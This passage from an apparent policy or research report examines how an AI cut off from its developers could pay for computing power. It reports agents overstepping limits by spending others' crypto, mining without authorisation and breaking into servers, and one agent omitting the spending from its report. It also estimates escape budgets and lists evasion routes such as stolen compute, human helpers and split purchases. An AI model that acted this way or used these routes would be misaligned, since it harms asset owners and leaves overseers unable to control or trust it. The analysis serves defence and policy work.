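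One cited agent earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. At those rates, an agent would earn about $870 a month and spend $730 on running costs, leaving $140 for everything else. One week of blogging is weak evidence, but the example shows how little an agent would need to earn to keep one copy running.

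Agents have been less reliable at larger jobs. Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only about 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. That figure is out of date, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

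*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, gave each of five AI agents 20 simulated vending machines to manage for 180 days. Four still did worse than a rule-based program for controlling stock. The models also ranked differently when the researchers divided each one's returns by its running cost. The second ranking would matter for an AI that pays its own bills, because a more capable model can cost more than the extra money it makes.

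*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tests whether agents obey the rules while they pursue a financial goal. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, covers agents that trade, set prices or wages, and use customer data. These agents work for someone, as AI agents usually do, so their situation is very different from that of an AI that is cut off.

A cut-off AI agent could find it easier to steal money than to earn it. *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* (Harvey, 2026) describes a security test in which OpenAI's coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex took funds from vulnerable crypto targets. An agent with that ability does not need customers to get money, although its victims give investigators a reason to look for it.

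### Agents that spent or mined cryptocurrency

The best-documented incident happened at OpenAI on 26 June 2026. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that an internal research model was updating a crypto trading app and had to run the code on a test version of Ethereum, which charged a fee in test tokens. These tokens have little real value, but the model had none and no permission to spend any.

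After failing to get free tokens, the model checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public. It found one with enough tokens and spent from it. According to its logs, it considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. It then left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI found out three months later, during an audit.

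Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported an earlier case in which an agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training, without being told to, and set off security alarms. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* traced ROME to a Chinese laboratory associated with Alibaba.

Other agents lost money from wallets their owners had approved. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes one that tried to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another into sending $100,000 in ether. A bank might have reversed those payments, but a blockchain cannot, so an AI that is cut off would need to avoid such mistakes.

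None of these agents was cut off. They ran on computers that their developers or owners could switch off, and there is no report that a privacy coin was involved. The OpenAI model also sought tokens to finish an assigned task, not to keep itself running. Its case is still relevant because it used someone else's money when the permitted route failed, and its developer took three months to notice.

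### Where a regulated firm stands in the way

A cut-off AI would have to acquire, hold, exchange and spend money to pay for computing. A regulated firm can block some of these steps but not others.

**Acquiring.** Wages and sales income usually arrive through a bank, a payment company or a freelance platform, which all check who is being paid. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents in commerce, points out that identity and money-laundering rules assume a human account holder, so it is unclear who the customer is when an agent controls the account. A cut-off AI has no deployer who could take responsibility for it. But no regulated firm is involved if a customer pays the AI directly in cryptocurrency, or if the AI steals coins from a self-hosted wallet.

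Mining Monero also needs no firm. Miners together earn 0.6 XMR about every two minutes, which was worth some $5.9 million a month at the price just after KuCoin's announcement, more than the peer-to-peer markets handle. However, miners compete until electricity and equipment use up most of the reward, so mining is a poor way for an AI to pay for rented machines. Mining on stolen machines would be profitable, but an AI that had them would already have the computing power it wanted the money for.

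An AI agent needs only a private key to hold cryptocurrency, and no firm has to approve it. Marino and Juels call this property sovereignty. Governments can tell a bank to freeze an account, but nobody can order the Bitcoin or Monero network to freeze coins. Stablecoins are an exception because their issuers can freeze them. An AI could also lose its coins if investigators seized the computer that held the only copy of its key.

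**Exchanging.** Allen and colleagues explain that financial regulation applies mainly where people convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money. An agent that keeps its own keys and trades directly with others may never do this, but it still needs someone willing to trade. An atomic swap protects both sides from theft but does not find a trading partner, and an escrow market can halt trading, as RetoSwap did twice in 2026.

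A cut-off AI would also be limited to part of the peer-to-peer market, because without a bank account it could not send or receive ordinary money in exchange for crypto.

**Spending.** The seller is a cloud or hosting company, which is not a financial firm and has no duty under the AMLR to identify its customers. Large providers generally ask for a payment card and an account anyway. Qu and colleagues describe a growing number of services that accept cryptocurrency for servers or for access to AI models. There seem to be no public figures on how many of these sellers exist, how many accept Monero, or how many GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) they would rent to one anonymous customer.

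New payment systems for AI agents do little to fill this gap for Monero. Allen and colleagues found that x402, a standard that lets software pay for web services automatically, and similar systems overwhelmingly use stablecoins.

Delistings also affect spending, because they make privacy coins less useful to sellers. A hosting company, for example, pays for electricity and rent in ordinary money, so if it accepts Monero, it has to sell the coins. From July 2027 it will not be able to do this through an account at an EU exchange. It can still legally accept Monero, but it may charge more for doing so or prefer bitcoin.

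### A computing budget

To estimate roughly how much computing power the peer-to-peer market could pay for, suppose it handles $2 million a month, the AI accounts for 10% of that, conversion costs 3%, and one GPU rents for $2.50 an hour. A month has about 730 hours.

1. The AI's share is 10% of $2 million, or $200,000.
2. After conversion, it has $194,000.
3. At $2.50 an hour, this buys 77,600 GPU-hours.
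4. Divided by 730 hours, that is about 106 GPUs running all month.

These could run many copies of a small model, but companies train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs or more. At the $1 an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for one system, $194,000 would run about 266 agents continuously for a month.

The $2 million is RetoSwap's estimated monthly volume in the spring of 2026, and two corrections bring it closer to what a cut-off AI could use. The first is to count only Bitcoin trades, which made up 66 of the 344 trades that Kopyciok and colleagues logged there in 2025. If those trades were of average size and the proportion has not changed, they come to about $380,000 a month, and a 10% share would pay for 20 GPUs. The second is to add eigenwallet's atomic swaps, which need no bank account and may come to roughly $2 million a month. A 10% share of both markets would pay for about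 127 GPUs. If RetoSwap never recovered from its second halt in June, the same share of the swaps alone would pay for about 106.

The corrected total is close to the original, but only because the errors cancel. An AI that was paid in Monero and needed bitcoin would also have to run eigenwallet's dealer software, because the ordinary app only swaps bitcoin for Monero.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were in the original calculation.

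| Assumption | Low value | GPUs | High value | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion cost | 0.8% | 109 | 10% | 99 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.25 | 213 | $5 | 53 |
| Monthly market | $1 million | 53 | $4 million | 213 |
| AI's share of the market | 1% | 11 | 30% | 319 |

Conversion cost hardly matters. Even a 10% loss, more than three times the original assumption, removes only seven GPUs. The rental price matters more, because doubling it halves the number of GPUs, and it varies a good deal with the type of chip and the length of the contract.

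The AI's share matters most because it is the hardest to estimate and has the widest plausible range. It also depends on a second, unstated assumption, that the AI has $200,000 a month to convert. The agent that earned $200 in a week from blog posts could rent less than half a GPU with that income. Income would limit an AI like that long before the size of the market did.

The $2 million market does not limit how much a successful thief can move without being identified. The owner of the $120 million in the June 2026 case converted at most $48 million into Monero, through an exchange and swap services rather than peer-to-peer markets. On the same terms, $48 million would rent about 25,500 GPUs for a month. But the conversion raised Monero's price by more than a quarter, and an AI that had to sell a similar amount to pay its bills would push the price down.

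Changes in Monero's price have little effect on the budget if the AI spends the money quickly. If it had been holding a month's budget in Monero when KuCoin announced the coin's delisting, the 15% fall in price would have cut the number of GPUs it could pay for from 106 to 90.

### Would privacy coins matter to a cut-off AI?

One view is that privacy coins will remain usable whatever exchanges do, because no firm has to approve a payment. Marino and Juels make a similar argument about cryptocurrency in general. The EU rule does not apply to private keys or the software for direct trades. Delistings could help an AI slightly by moving more people to markets that do not require identification.

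This is correct about the protocol but overstated about the market. Marino and Juels themselves say that governments can sometimes exert control where people exchange crypto for ordinary money, goods or other coins, although users can get around it. Peer-to-peer markets have also stayed small despite the delistings.

A more cautious view is that privacy coins will remain usable only for small sums. The budget and the trouble ransomware victims have buying enough Monero both support this.

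But small sums might be enough. A hundred GPUs would not let an AI compete with a major laboratory, but it could manage with far fewer if it only had to avoid being switched off. Qu and colleagues argue that a group of copies can persist if new ones start faster than defenders can take them down. Whether $194,000 a month is a small sum therefore depends on how quickly defenders find the copies, which nobody has measured outside a laboratory.

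The third view is that privacy coins hardly matter, because an AI has alternatives:

- **Bitcoin** is easier to buy and sell in large amounts, and more sellers accept it.
- **Stablecoins** are what most payment systems for agents use.
- **A human helper** with a verified account could pay for computing in ordinary money. The helper might be a sympathiser, an employee who thinks the AI is a remote client, or someone it pays.
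- **Stolen computing** needs no money at all.

The incidents so far fit this view. ROME used its developers' computers, and OpenAI's model used tokens it found. Grigera Naón also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran code on its servers. The 2026 replication tests also fit it, since the models in Zhou and Freeman's study and in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* did not have to rent anything.

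Each alternative has a weakness that Monero does not share. Issuers can freeze stablecoins, as Tether did in the June case, and investigators can trace bitcoin payments. A helper can be arrested, change sides or keep the money, and the owners of hijacked machines can notice and disconnect them. Monero is most useful to an AI that somebody is already looking for, because it breaks the link between the source of the money and the servers it pays for.

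That advantage is real but narrow. An AI might use Monero for one step between receiving stolen bitcoin and paying a host, much as thieves do. Without Monero, it could still pay but would lose some secrecy. Either way, it would have to hide the servers, which investigators can find through network traffic, a suspicious host or the AI's own activity. The evidence favours the third view for an AI that can steal computing power. Privacy coins matter more for an AI that has to rent openly while investigators follow its money, though probably only for modest sums.

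### The comparison with criminals

Criminals who cannot use banks are the closest precedent for a cut-off AI. Losing access has made their business slower and more expensive but has rarely ended it. They recruit people with clean accounts, use careless exchanges and accept worse prices. Darknet markets kept operating through every round of delistings. A capable AI could probably do some of the same things.

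In some ways an AI's position is easier than a human criminal's. A drug dealer eventually wants to buy a house and a car, and the sellers want ordinary money and may have to report large cash payments. An AI mainly needs computing power, which it can buy online. It can also negotiate with hundreds of people at once, and the threat of prison does not deter it.

In other ways, a cut-off AI is in a harder position than a criminal gang. A gang can leave its coins untouched for five years until the police lose interest, while an AI that rents servers may stop running if it misses a monthly payment. Criminals also have passports, and many open accounts before anyone suspects them. They can also meet a buyer in person and sell their coins for cash. A cut-off AI has to persuade someone else to do these things, and if that person keeps the money, it cannot go to court or easily threaten them.

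The comparison is also weakest for the largest sums, because big launderers usually rely on an exchange or a broker at some point, often with a false or borrowed identity. Their success is better evidence that identity checks fail than that people can do without exchanges. An AI that could pass those checks would no longer be cut off, so the missing 2026 scores for identity checks matter more here than Monero's cryptography.

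### What wider bans could add

A government worried about a cut-off AI could go further than the AMLR and forbid people to own privacy coins. The AI would not obey, so the ban could work only by removing the people the AI trades with. Law-abiding dealers, arbitrators and merchants would leave, and conversion would become slower and more expensive. If the peer-to-peer market shrank by half, the original budget would fall from 106 GPUs to 53. The remaining traders would already be willing to break the law and might ask fewer questions.

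A ban on owning privacy coins would burden mostly lawful users, because it would make them offenders without any evidence of wrongdoing. To enforce it, the police would have to search devices or rely on informants, which would be very intrusive and would only modestly reduce an AI's budget.

A narrower law could bar companies that sell computing power from accepting privacy coins. People could still own the coins and pay each other with them. However, an AI could first swap its Monero for bitcoin, at a cost of a few per cent, and pay with that. The table shows that a cost of this size makes little difference.

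Identity checks on large purchases of computing power would do more, because they would apply regardless of how the customer paid. The US Department of Commerce proposed such checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. However, some journalists and activists have good reasons to rent servers anonymously, and small hosting companies would have to store identity documents that thieves could steal. A threshold could exempt small customers, but an AI could then split its purchases among many sellers. The checks also would not stop an AI from using stolen computing power.

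Another proposal is to identify the agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls this "Know Your Agent" and divides it into five checks:

1. Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it?
2. What can it do, and which model does it run on?
3. Which accounts may it use, and how much may it spend?
4. What evidence links its actions to someone's instructions?
5. Who can stop it or put things right if something goes wrong?

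A cut-off AI would fail most of these tests, including the first. Sellers who applied them could therefore turn it away while still serving agents that work for identified people, and Monero's human users would lose nothing. But an AI could claim to be human, so sellers would have to verify people as well, which would bring back the drawbacks of identity checks on computing.

Spending limits have a similar weakness. Allen and colleagues discuss caps on what an agent can spend and automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend it when it behaves oddly. These controls can protect the owner of a wallet that has them built in, but they do not restrict coins that an AI has moved to a new key of its own.

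Developers can act before an AI is cut off. Marino and Juels recommend testing models for the ability to use cryptocurrency before release, and adapting fraud-detection systems to spot agents on public ledgers. Spotting agents this way would work much better on Bitcoin than on Monero. After the June incident, OpenAI stopped models from connecting to the internet during similar tests and extended its monitoring to all model activity, with immediate alerts if a model goes online without permission. Such controls place no burden on Monero's lawful users, but they need to catch an agent within minutes or hours, and OpenAI took three months in the June case.
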